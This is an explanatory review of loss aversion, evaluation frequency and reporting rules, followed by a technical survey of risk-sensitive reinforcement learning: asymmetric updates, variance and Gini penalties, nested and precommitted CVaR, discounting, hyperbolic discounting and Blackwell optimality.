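Even if people reliably take less risk when they decide and see results more often, loss aversion may not be the reason. That explanation requires most people to have a λ above 1, and researchers disagree about whether this is generally true. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2018) argue that losses matter more than equal gains in some situations but not others. They also argue that economists have often used loss aversion to explain choices with simpler causes, such as a preference for leaving things as they are. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Moderating Loss Aversion*. They found loss aversion across samples totaling more than 17,000 people, though it was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing.

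Meta-analyses have not resolved the question. Brown and colleagues got their average of about 2 by pooling published estimates obtained by many methods. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018), looked only at choices between gambles with possible gains and losses, and refitted a common model to the original data. Their estimate was about 1.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 1.5.

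The theory explains the laboratory results better with the lower figure. It predicts that a person with a λ of 1.3 will refuse Gneezy and Potters' gamble one round at a time but accept it in blocks of three, while a person with a λ of 2 will refuse it either way. Schwaiger and colleagues assumed a λ of 1.6 in deriving their predictions, along with a curved value function and distorted probabilities. They note that the same model would predict refusal in both groups with Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25.

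But a λ of 1.3 makes share prices harder to explain. An investor with that λ would have to evaluate results every five to seven weeks to find shares no better than a safe investment. With yearly evaluation, shares would look so attractive that the equity premium would again need some other explanation. People could be more loss-averse about savings than about a few euros in an experiment, but then we could learn little from the experiments about how strong the effect should be for savings.

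The λ that researchers measure also depends on the gambles they offer. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Walasek and Stewart showed people sets of even-chance gambles. When the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss, as in many experiments, people behaved as though they were loss-averse. When gains and losses had the same range, the loss aversion disappeared, and when losses had the wider range, it reversed. People may judge each amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen, so a $10 loss would feel large in a set of small losses.

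Schwaiger and colleagues looked for the mechanism by asking 982 of their participants how they had perceived the investment. If frequent evaluation makes losses more painful, students who bet round by round should have worried more and thought losses more likely. They clearly did so only in the condition with returns of +230 or −90 percent. In the most realistic condition, students who had committed for three rounds reported larger and more likely losses than the others, yet still invested more. Having more money at risk may account for their answers, but one would not expect those answers if they had taken more risk because they noticed fewer losses.

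Another possible cause is that people misjudge long-run results. Klos (2013), in *Myopic Loss Aversion: Potential Causes of Replication Failures*, argues that people find it hard to work out long-run returns from yearly ones, so showing them the long-run figures changes their choices. Asking people what they expected to have at the end also reduced the effect. In the year-long study, participants who saw graphs of past five-year returns invested 4.2 points more in American shares, but 6.2 points less in foreign shares, than those who saw graphs of one-year returns. Neither loss aversion nor Tversky and Kahneman's full theory predicts the lower investment in foreign shares. People seem to have responded to whatever stood out in the graphs, since foreign shares had a few years of very high returns that were much less noticeable over five years.

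The loss-free group in Thaler and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that losses matter. No other explanation mentioned here accounts for that group's results as simply. The theory is probably right about some people some of the time, but we cannot infer the size of the effect from an average λ.

### Company managers

Managers face a different problem because their results are reported to other people. A factory or a research programme costs money now and brings in revenue years later, so it lowers profits in the next few reports even if it is certain to succeed. A manager who fears the reaction to a bad quarter has a reason to cut such spending, even if they are neither loss-averse nor risk-averse. Evidence that frequent reporting reduces investment is therefore mainly evidence that managers avoid spending that hurts their near-term results.

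American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reporting between 1950 and 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, compared companies that began to report more often with companies whose schedule stayed the same, and found that investment fell substantially in the first group. After further tests, the researchers concluded that short-sighted management best explained the fall, though closer scrutiny might also reduce investment by stopping wasteful projects.

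Britain made listed companies issue quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that the requirement had no significant effect on investment. Investment also did not rise among companies that stopped issuing the statements once they were optional, although fewer than one in ten had stopped by the end of 2015.

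These results conflict less than they appear to. A British company could meet the requirement with a short description of its business and few figures, so its managers did not necessarily have a quarterly profit figure to protect, while managers at most of the American companies did. But the American evidence is more than half a century old, and company ownership, accounting rules and sources of information have changed since then. The British study is therefore a better guide to modern markets, though it is a weaker test of the effects of full quarterly accounts.

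The United States may soon provide newer evidence. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule that would let companies file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The public had until 6 July to comment. As of 8 August, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

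Many objections concern what investors would lose. The Council of Institutional Investors argues in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer reports would make it harder for investors to spot a change in a company's performance in time. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, published on 24 November 2026 when the plan was still a proposal, a group of Wharton professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harm.

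If the SEC adopts the rule, the results will need careful interpretation, because companies would choose their own schedule and those that switch may already differ from the rest. A company about to start a long, expensive project has a good reason to report less often, and so does one that expects bad news. If a company switches because it is about to start such a project, its investment could rise even if the new schedule had no effect on its managers.

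## What happens when a learning agent is penalised for risk at every step?

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so it is risk-neutral, and step-by-step rewards alone don't make an agent loss-averse. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write that average step by step:

E[R₁ + γE[R₂ + γE[R₃ + …]]]

Each E is the average over what may happen at that step, given everything that has happened so far. Taking these averages backwards from the last step gives the same number as averaging over complete runs, so an algorithm can learn from one step at a time and still maximise the total. Most other ways of scoring outcomes lack this property. If a designer gives bad outcomes extra weight or subtracts a penalty for variation at each step, the number of steps can change which policy scores best.

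### When disappointments count more than pleasant surprises

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q of the return that will follow each action in each situation. After every step it compares the old estimate with what has just happened:

surprise = reward + γ × (best estimate for the next situation) − Q

It then adds a small fraction of the surprise to Q. A rule from 2002, which Shen and colleagues discuss, first multiplies pleasant surprises by 1 − κ and disappointments by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. If κ is 1/3, a disappointment moves the estimate twice as far as an equally large pleasant surprise. The ratio (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) therefore has the same role as λ.

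This agent behaves differently from one that doubles its losses at each step, despite the resemblance. In the earlier gamble, it pays 3 and then receives either 10 or 0 on a coin toss. Its estimate m of what follows the payment settles where the weighted surprises cancel out. With κ = 1/3, this happens when 10 − m = 2m, so m is 3.33. The whole gamble is worth −3 + 3.33 = 0.33, so this agent accepts it, while the loss-doubling agent refuses. If a sure 5 replaces the coin toss, the deal is worth the full 2 to this agent, because it gives no extra weight to a cost it already expects.

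Frequent results still make this agent more cautious, because each one can fall below its estimate. In Samuelson's bet, which wins 200 or loses 100 on a coin toss, an agent with κ = 3/7 gives results below its estimate 2.5 times as much weight as results above it. Without discounting, one toss is worth −14.3 to the agent. Two tosses are worth −28.6 if it updates its estimates after each, but 18.2 if it learns only the combined result. Like Samuelson's colleague, it refuses a single bet but accepts repeated ones, provided that it sees only the combined result.

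A negative κ reverses the effect, so more frequent results make the agent more willing to take losing bets. An agent with κ = −3/7 values an even chance of winning 100 or losing 200 at 14.3, although the bet loses 50 on average. It values two such bets at 28.6 if it sees each result and at −18.2 if it sees only the sum.

Shen and colleagues extended the rule to a wide family of curves and proved that the estimates converge, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. The condition matters because a payment counts as a disappointment until the agent has learned what it leads to, and an agent that gives up on the action too early never corrects its estimate.

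They also compared the rule with human behaviour. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three decisions per round. The amount they invested determined which stock they were offered next. Bold choices led to an average gain of about 90 per round and cautious ones to an average loss of about 10. Seventeen people mostly took the best path, but six mostly took the worst. A model that transforms surprises fitted the choices 500 points better than ordinary Q-learning on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. A model that transforms each reward as it arrives, which is closer to step-by-step loss aversion, improved the fit by only 23 points.

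This is some evidence that people compare results with what they expected instead of with zero, although it comes from a single game. Most players' fitted curves implied caution about pleasant surprises and risk-seeking about unpleasant ones, which doesn't support a simple double weight on disappointments. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a simpler experiment, in which people learned the values of options with equal averages but different variances. The more risk-averse participants learned faster from disappointments.

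### Variance per step and variance per run

A designer can also leave the updates alone and subtract a penalty for variance. The usual choice was the variance of the return, which measures how much the total differs from one run to the next. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, proposed penalising the variance of single rewards instead. They define the average reward J and the per-step variance ν² as

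J = (1 − γ) × E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

ν² = (1 − γ) × E[(R₁ − J)² + γ(R₂ − J)² + γ²(R₃ − J)² + …]

and train the agent to maximise J − cν², where c sets the strength of the penalty.

They also proved that the two variances are related:

return variance ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

The return differs from its own mean by the discounted sum of the deviations R − J. Multiplying that sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the deviations, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. So if an agent's rewards vary little from step to step, its return also varies little from run to run.

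The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. If a new coin toss decides each reward, the return variance is about 50. If one toss at the start decides all of them, it is 10,000, the most the guarantee allows. The per-step variance is 1 in both cases, so a per-step penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer separate tosses to a single one.

The opposite failure occurs when rewards vary but nothing is uncertain. Bisi and colleagues give an example with two paths that an agent can repeat for ever. One alternates between a gain and a loss of about 1. The other alternates between a loss of 10 and a gain of slightly more than 10, which offsets the loss after discounting. At first both paths have an average reward of zero, but the per-step variance is 1/γ on the first and 100/γ on the second. Bisi and colleagues then add a small bonus that raises the average reward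 to ε/(1 + γ) on the second path and half as much on the first.

Each path's total never varies, so the return variance is zero on both. An agent penalised for return variance therefore chooses the second path, which earns more, but an agent penalised for per-step variance may choose the first. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the second path earns 0.26 per step and the first earns 0.13, but the second path's per-step variance is about 110 higher. A penalty weight c of little more than 0.001 is enough to make the agent choose the first path.

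Bisi and colleagues consider this an advantage. A low return variance may suit a long-term investment judged by its profit at the end of the year, but in most other investments somebody checks the interim results. Banks monitor the risk of their trading positions every day, and a trader may be in trouble for a loss today even if he is certain to recover it tomorrow. Whether the agent is right to avoid the loss of 10 depends on what the loss would lead to. If it could make the bank fail or force it to sell its holdings, the loss does harm that the rewards don't include. If it has no further consequences, the agent gives up money for a smoother record. Variance is also a crude measure of risk, because unusually good days raise it as much as unusually bad ones.

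These agents treat the gamble from earlier differently. In the table, both variance penalties have a weight of 0.1, there is no discounting, and refusing is worth 0. The last row gives the score per step, and the other rows give the score for the whole deal.

| Agent | Pay 3, then get 10 or 0 | Pay 3, then get a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every negative reward | −1 | −1 |
| Doubles every disappointment | 0.33 | 2 |
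| Penalty on return variance | −0.5 | 2 |
| Penalty on per-step variance | −1.85 | −0.6 |

Like the agent that doubles its losses, the agent with the per-step penalty refuses the sure 5. It refuses because −3 and 5 are far apart, and it would still refuse if the 5 came first.

Per-step variance also has a practical advantage. To estimate the return variance, an algorithm has to square the total reward of a whole run, which makes its updates noisy. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the squares of single rewards are much easier to work with. Their method lets a designer use any ordinary risk-neutral algorithm with modified rewards, and it outperformed many earlier risk-averse methods on simulated robots. They acknowledge that the policy with the lowest per-step variance may not have the lowest return variance.

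### A larger prize that keeps the agent away

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *An Alternative to Variance* that the substitute can fail badly. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal and receives a fixed positive reward. The shortest route crosses a square with a random reward that also averages −1, and a slightly longer route avoids it. A risk-averse agent should take the longer route, where the total reward is always the same and the return variance is zero.

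Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 makes this route more profitable without adding any uncertainty. But it also raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4, because the goal reward is now further from the rewards at the other steps. These figures match a route with ten steps that each earn −1 and one step that earns the goal reward.

By the same figures, a strong enough penalty keeps the agent from the goal altogether. An agent that wanders forever receives −1 at every step, with no variance, so its score is −1. With a goal reward of 10, an agent that takes the safe route averages 0 per step and scores −10c, which is better than wandering only if c is below 0.1. With a goal reward of 20, it averages 0.91 and scores 0.91 − 36.4c, which is better only if c is below about 0.052. For a goal reward g, the limit is 1.1/(g + 1), so the penalty needed to keep the agent from the goal gets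 weaker as the reward grows.

Training can make this worse. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the agent learns from the modified reward

r − cr² + 2cry

where y is its current average reward. Early in training, before the agent has found the goal, y is about −1. With c = 0.1, an ordinary step then has a modified reward of −0.9, while the goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24. Luo and colleagues report that this modification did prevent the agent from reaching the goal in their experiments.

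The penalty falls on any reward that differs from the rest, even a guaranteed gain at the end of a run. The agent in the maze is therefore avoiding the goal's unusual reward, rather than an early loss or uncertainty. The same penalty can discourage an agent from any task with many small costs and one large payoff. Applying the penalty to the return of the whole run removes the problem, because a guaranteed bonus doesn't change the variance of that return.

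Penalising the variance of the return means that a change of units can alter which policy is best, because doubling all the rewards doubles the average return but quadruples the variance. Luo and colleagues instead penalise the Gini deviation of the return, which is half the average gap between the totals of two independent runs and doubles when the rewards double. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of how much returns vary. Those based on variance made training unstable, while the Gini deviation and a measure based on the worst outcomes consistently gave high returns.

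### Taking the worst outcomes again at each stage

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of possible outcomes, where the designer chooses α. With α = 0.1, the agent is judged on the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Unlike variance, CVaR does not penalise an agent for doing unexpectedly well.

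CVaR is easy to apply to a single decision, but in a sequence of decisions the designer must also choose when to apply it. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, illustrate this choice with a two-stage problem. At stage A, the agent can go left and lose 4 for certain, or go right. If it goes right, it gains 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to stage B. There it can go right and end with 0, or go left for a 0.9 chance of 1 and a 0.1 chance of −2.

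Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent is still at A. It reaches B with a probability of exactly one tenth, so the outcomes at B make up the worst tenth of all outcomes. Their average is 0 if the agent plans to go right at B and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it plans to go left, so going left is the better plan. But if the agent reaches B and then considers the worst tenth of outcomes from there, going left is worth −2 and going right is worth 0. It therefore abandons its plan and goes right, a policy worth 0 instead of 0.7 when judged from A.

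One remedy is to judge risk only from the start, which Gagne and Dayan call the precommitted version. The agent adjusts α as events unfold. At B it is already in the worst tenth of outcomes, so it raises α to 1 to get the best average result and goes left as planned.

The nested version applies CVaR at every stage, with the same α, to the scores from the next stage. Going right at B scores 0, and the agent uses that score in its calculation at A, so it never makes a plan that it will later abandon. In this problem, it goes right at both stages.

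Gagne and Dayan then add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at B, there is now a 10 percent chance of moving to D, from there a 10 percent chance of moving to E, and at E a 10 percent chance of losing 5. The other outcomes at D and E are 0. The nested calculation works backwards:

- At E, the worst tenth is the loss of 5, so E is worth −5.
- At D, the worst tenth is moving to E, so D is worth −5.
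- At B, the worst tenth is moving to D, so B is worth −5.
- At A, the worst tenth after going right is moving to B, so going right is worth −5.

The agent therefore goes left and takes the certain loss of 4. From A, the chance of losing 5 was only 1 in 10,000, and going right would have gained 1.8 on average. If the agent applied CVaR once to the final results, going right at both stages would be worth −0.005.

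The excess caution comes from repetition. An agent that takes the worst tenth at each of four stages protects itself against the worst ten-thousandth of outcomes. If the designer divides the same task into more stages and leaves α unchanged, the agent can become more cautious even though the possible results are the same. With a milder setting of α = 0.5 at every stage, going right is worth about 1.6 and the agent chooses it. Repetition can also increase risk-taking, since an agent that looked at the best tenth at each stage would pursue very unlikely rewards.

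Gagne and Dayan compared the three versions in a simulated grid above a pit of lava. The agent could leave on the right and gain 3, leave on the left and lose 2, or slip off the bottom and lose 15. Moving right carried twice the chance of slipping. With α = 0.18, the precommitted agent headed right from every position. The agent that judged risk afresh at each step set off to the right but turned back if it slipped. The nested agent gave up on the right-hand exit at the start. With much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike.

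### What consistency is worth

The nested version needs only the agent's current situation and a value for each situation that might follow, so it fits easily into algorithms that learn step by step. For this reason, *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), a paper on training language models on human preferences, uses a nested measure, although it describes such measures as more conservative. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), planners using nested CVaR had less severe bad outcomes than risk-neutral planners. This shows that the method reduces risk, but not that judging risk at every stage is better than judging it once.

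A consistent agent is easier to predict, because it will do later what it plans to do now. But consistency doesn't require nested CVaR, since maximising the ordinary average is also consistent, and so is the precommitted version. The drawback of the precommitted version is that the agent must keep track of how lucky it has been, and it takes larger risks after bad luck. In the grid, it heads for the goal from the row just above the lava, though it would have given up if it had started there. An overseer who saw only that part of the run could easily conclude that the agent was reckless.

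Nested scores are also hard to interpret. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that they can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, and that two plans with the same distribution of totals can have different scores. For example, the agent that weighs disappointments more heavily, which uses Shen and colleagues' nested method, valued the same two coin tosses at −28.6 or 18.2 depending on whether it saw the first result. For CVaR and most other common measures, a designer can avoid this by scoring the whole run and adding a variable to the agent's description of its situation, but this makes the problem larger to solve.

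In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, Yu and Shen (2023) mix CVaR with the ordinary average at each step. They prove that the resulting measure is time-consistent and convert the problem into a risk-neutral one with modified rewards and extra actions. Their method reduced the variance of the results in two simple tasks.

A nested measure makes most sense when each stage has its own consequences, for example when a fund must meet a legal requirement every day. If only the final total matters, the designer should score the final total, or at least account for the number of stages when setting α.

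### Tasks that never end

An agent in a continuing task has no final total reward to score. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) consider agents that must keep learning for ever while their surroundings or their own tolerance for risk may change. They require that the agent can calculate risk from a finite memory and that new observations continue to influence its assessments and behaviour.

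Rojas and Lee argue that neither kind of measure meets both requirements. A measure applied once, at a fixed time, ignores everything that happens afterwards, and postponing that time without limit would require the agent to have unlimited memory. A nested measure relies on the agent ranking future prospects consistently at all later times, so they conclude that new observations cannot change the ranking without invalidating the earlier calculation.

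The argument against one-off measures is sound if the agent can apply the measure only once. The argument against nested measures is overstated. Consistency requires that if one prospect will look at least as good as another tomorrow, whatever happens, it also looks at least as good today. An agent can satisfy this and still respond to news, for example by planning to sell if prices fall and hold if they rise. But it cannot revise how it responds, so Rojas and Lee's objection applies to an agent whose attitude to risk changes, or whose surroundings change in ways its model left out.

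Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, developed algorithms for a broad class of nested measures in tasks without an end, and proved that a planning method and a learning method both converge to the best policy. The result shows that the lack of an ending doesn't prevent nested measures from working. It doesn't contradict Rojas and Lee's concern about changing rules, because the rules in Wang and Delage's setting are fixed.

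Rojas and Lee propose ergodic risk measures, which an agent can calculate accurately from a limited stretch of recent experience and which need not be consistent for all time. Their agent maximises the long-run average of a risk measure applied to single rewards. They tested this with CVaR in two small tasks. In one, the agent chose between a state that gave a reward of about −0.7 every time and a state that gave about −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability. The second state's average reward is higher, but its worst reward is lower. When the researchers lowered CVaR's α from 0.9 to 0.1 at step 50,000, the agent moved from the second state to the first. In the other task, the rewards changed twice, and each time the agent found the state with the better CVaR.

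The agent therefore adapts as intended, but neither state in the tests requires it to accept a loss now for a gain later. The proposal brings back the problems of judging each step separately. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another alternates between rewards of −10 and 21. The second earns an average of 5.5 per step with no uncertainty, but the worst quarter of its rewards are all −10, so an agent that maximises the CVaR of its long-run single rewards with α = 0.25 chooses the first. Per-step variance, which Rojas and Lee also allow as a measure, has the same problem with large, predictable payoffs.

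Their main results for choosing a policy also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, at least until the environment next changes. An agent that can go bankrupt for good, or break a machine that nobody will repair, doesn't satisfy this assumption. For such an agent, a long-run average of single rewards may leave out the best reason for avoiding an early loss.

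## How does the discount factor change the risks an agent takes?

Discounting gives an agent in an endless task a finite total to maximise. If the agent earns 1 at every step and the discount factor is γ, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Steps beyond the horizon still carry about a third of the total weight.

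The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in real time depends on how often the agent acts. If a designer makes a robot act ten times as often and leaves γ at 0.99, the robot looks a tenth as far ahead. To keep the same horizon in real time, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.999.

We can also read 1 − γ as a constant chance that the task ends after each step, whatever the agent does, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. A reward t steps away then arrives with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total for the same task without this chance of ending. This may describe a robot that somebody could switch off at any time. More often the chance of ending is artificial, because the designer chose γ to keep the total finite or to make training stable,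 but the agent still behaves as though its task might end at any moment.

An agent with a low discount factor can refuse early losses that lead to larger gains later. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 2 for certain ten steps later. The trade's discounted value is −1 + 2γ¹⁰, which is positive only if γ exceeds about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the trade at −0.30 and refuses it, even though the trade has no risk and the agent's effective horizon is ten steps.

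### When a short horizon makes an agent bolder

Discounting has the opposite effect in an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026). At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1. The risky action has a 1 percent chance of moving the agent into a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risk at every step until it enters the bad state. The safe action has a positive value only because the agent can take the risky one at the next step.

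The agent gains 1 immediately, while the losses from a fall begin one step later and add up to 10γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 90, and a 1 percent chance of losing 90 costs only 0.9 on average. The risk is worth taking as long as

1 > 0.01 × 10γ/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the expected loss is 1.9 and the agent plays safe. Without discounting, the gamble is terrible. The agent earns 1 per step for 100 steps on average, loses all of it in the first ten steps after the fall, and goes on losing.

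As in the earlier gambles, a low γ shrinks whatever comes late, so the agent is timid when the loss comes first and bold when it comes last. If gains and losses alternate, raising γ can change the choice more than once. For example, a deal might give the agent 4 now, take away 13 at the next step and give 10 at the step after that, for a total gain of 1. Agents with γ below 0.5 accept it for the immediate 4, those with γ between 0.5 and 0.8 refuse because of the loss of 13, and those with γ above 0.8 accept because of the final 10. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore makes the agent more far-sighted but leads it to make a worse choice, because it refuses a deal with a positive total.

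The hazard interpretation helps explain the boldness. With γ = 0.9, the agent acts as though the task will probably end soon whatever it does, so it has little future to protect. Real hazards often depend on what the agent does, and a constant γ can't represent this dependence. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a discount factor that can vary with the agent's situation and action. Pitis also proves that some task with a fixed γ gives the best policy its correct value. But that task can give other policies the wrong values, which matters when estimating how much worse a careless policy would be.

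### Quick attempts and careful ones

A low γ also encourages risk because checking and preparation delay the reward, which reduces its value. Suppose one method succeeds immediately with probability p, while another always succeeds but takes ten steps longer. A risk-neutral agent rewarded only for success prefers the quick method if p exceeds γ¹⁰, which is about 60 percent at γ = 0.95. It accepts the risk because a ten-step delay reduces the expected discounted reward as much as a 40 percent chance of failure.

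*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between accuracy and length for language models that reason before answering. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest achievable chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful attempts on average. If γ is below some threshold, the model may give up accuracy to finish sooner.

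Their experiments support this. They lowered γ as far as they could without reducing training accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's answers became 22 percent shorter while its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. When they lowered γ further with another model, its answers became even shorter, but its accuracy could fall.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language model agents to complete tasks across simulated phone and computer applications. Lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95 per turn reduced the completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The discounted agents used fewer turns, and most of the losses were on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to agents skipping necessary steps. The experiment shows that discounting can make agents less thorough, but it doesn't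 show that they weighed the risk of failure and accepted it.

Lowering the discount factor γ can improve an agent's behaviour by discouraging wasted turns. In *GEM* (2025), a language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower values of γ moved it towards binary search, the fastest reliable method.

### A dislike of risk that fades

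Discounting can also weaken a risk-averse agent's dislike of risk. Thoppe and colleagues study exponential utility, where the agent minimises the average of e^(−λ × return). A larger λ (not the loss-aversion coefficient) gives low returns more weight. If the agent scores the whole run once, discounting multiplies a gamble t steps away by γᵗ, which has the same effect as replacing λ with λγᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the effective λ is about a third of its original value for a gamble ten steps away and about a hundredth for one 44 steps away.

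An agent with exponential utility is almost risk-neutral about small stakes, so it takes more risks as discounting shrinks the stakes over the run. In the example with the risky action, an agent with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.11 would avoid that action for nearly 40 steps and then start taking it, although nothing in the task had changed. An overseer who watched only the first 30 steps would overestimate its caution.

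Thoppe and colleagues avoid this by applying the same λ at every step, which makes the measure nested. The agent then values the risky action at −47.6 and the safe one at 0, so it always chooses the safe action. However, the resulting policy may not be the best by the original measure. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method on a slippery path beside a cliff, again with γ = 0.9. The risk-neutral agent took the short route near the edge, and agents with stronger risk aversion learned more cautious routes.

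### When the hazard is uncertain

A constant γ corresponds to a hazard that the agent knows exactly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on an earlier result about an agent that doesn't know the hazard. If it considers high hazards exponentially less likely than low ones, it should weight a reward t steps away by

1/(1 + kt)

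where k is the average hazard it expects. This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then levels off.

The discount curve levels off because the longer a task continues, the more likely it is that its chance of ending at each step is low. Suppose an agent thinks this chance is equally likely to be 50 percent or 1 percent. At first, the agent puts the probability of surviving the next step at about 75 percent. If the task is still running after ten steps, the 50 percent chance is very unlikely to be the true one, and the probability of surviving one more step rises to about 99 percent.

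Hyperbolic discounting can reproduce a common reversal in people's preferences. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but would choose the larger sum if the payments were 365 and 366 days away. An agent with a constant γ makes the same choice in both cases.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, varied the discount curve and risk aversion separately. Each agent moves through a grid and must choose one of six targets at different distances. Five of the targets give one of two rewards with equal probability. The risk-averse agents use exponential utility, with λ set to 0.5 or 1.5. The table shows the best target for each agent.

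| Agent | Constant γ of 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| λ = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| λ = 1.5 | a sure 20, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Switching from a constant γ to the hyperbolic curve makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose later ones. The risk-neutral agent is deciding between the two nearest targets, which are two moves apart. Over those two moves, a reward keeps 64 percent of its weight under the constant γ but only 50 percent under the hyperbolic curve. The risk-averse agents reject both of these targets because either one may yield no reward. They choose among the later targets, where the hyperbolic curve discounts delay less steeply than the constant γ. Between the last two targets, for example, a reward keeps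 83 percent of its weight under the hyperbolic curve but only 64 percent under the constant γ.

Moghimi and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the nearest targets were not the safest, and other payoffs could produce a different pattern. But the example shows that we can't infer from a new discount curve alone how it will affect an agent's risk-taking.

Hyperbolic discounting also requires the agent to keep track of time. If it measures every delay from the present, it may plan to wait for the $1.1 million and then change its mind on day 365. Moghimi and colleagues criticise Fedus and colleagues for using a policy that ignores elapsed time. Moghimi and colleagues' version measures delays from the start of the run and adjusts its policy as time passes. It learned faster in a simple task and scored higher on Atari video games.

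### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

In a continuing task, an agent can maximise its average reward per step over an endless run instead of discounting. In Thoppe and colleagues' example, the safe action averages 0. The risky action averages −10, because the agent is certain to fall eventually and then stays in the bad state. The average would still be −10 even if the chance of falling were one in a million per step. Someone who needed the agent for only a thousand steps would want it to take that risk, so removing the discount can make an agent too cautious for its owner's needs.

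The average reward also leaves out any return gathered in finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A single loss of 1 followed ten steps later by a single gain of 2 doesn't change the long-run average, so an agent that maximizes this average is indifferent to the trade. It will accept any early loss for a lasting improvement, but has no reason to keep the loss small.

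Blackwell optimality resolves such ties. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy accepts the deal, because the deal is profitable at every γ above 0.933. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the converse does not always hold.

Every task with finitely many states and actions has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' returns. Unless that difference is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a largest value of γ at which any two of them change order. A policy that is best just above this value remains best as γ rises toward 1.

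Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which any policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell-optimal. In the example with the risky action, this threshold is 1/1.1. If the chance of falling is p instead of 1 percent, it is 1/(1 + 10p).

| Chance of falling per step | γ needed to play safe | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.909 | 11 steps |
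| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | about 1,000 steps |
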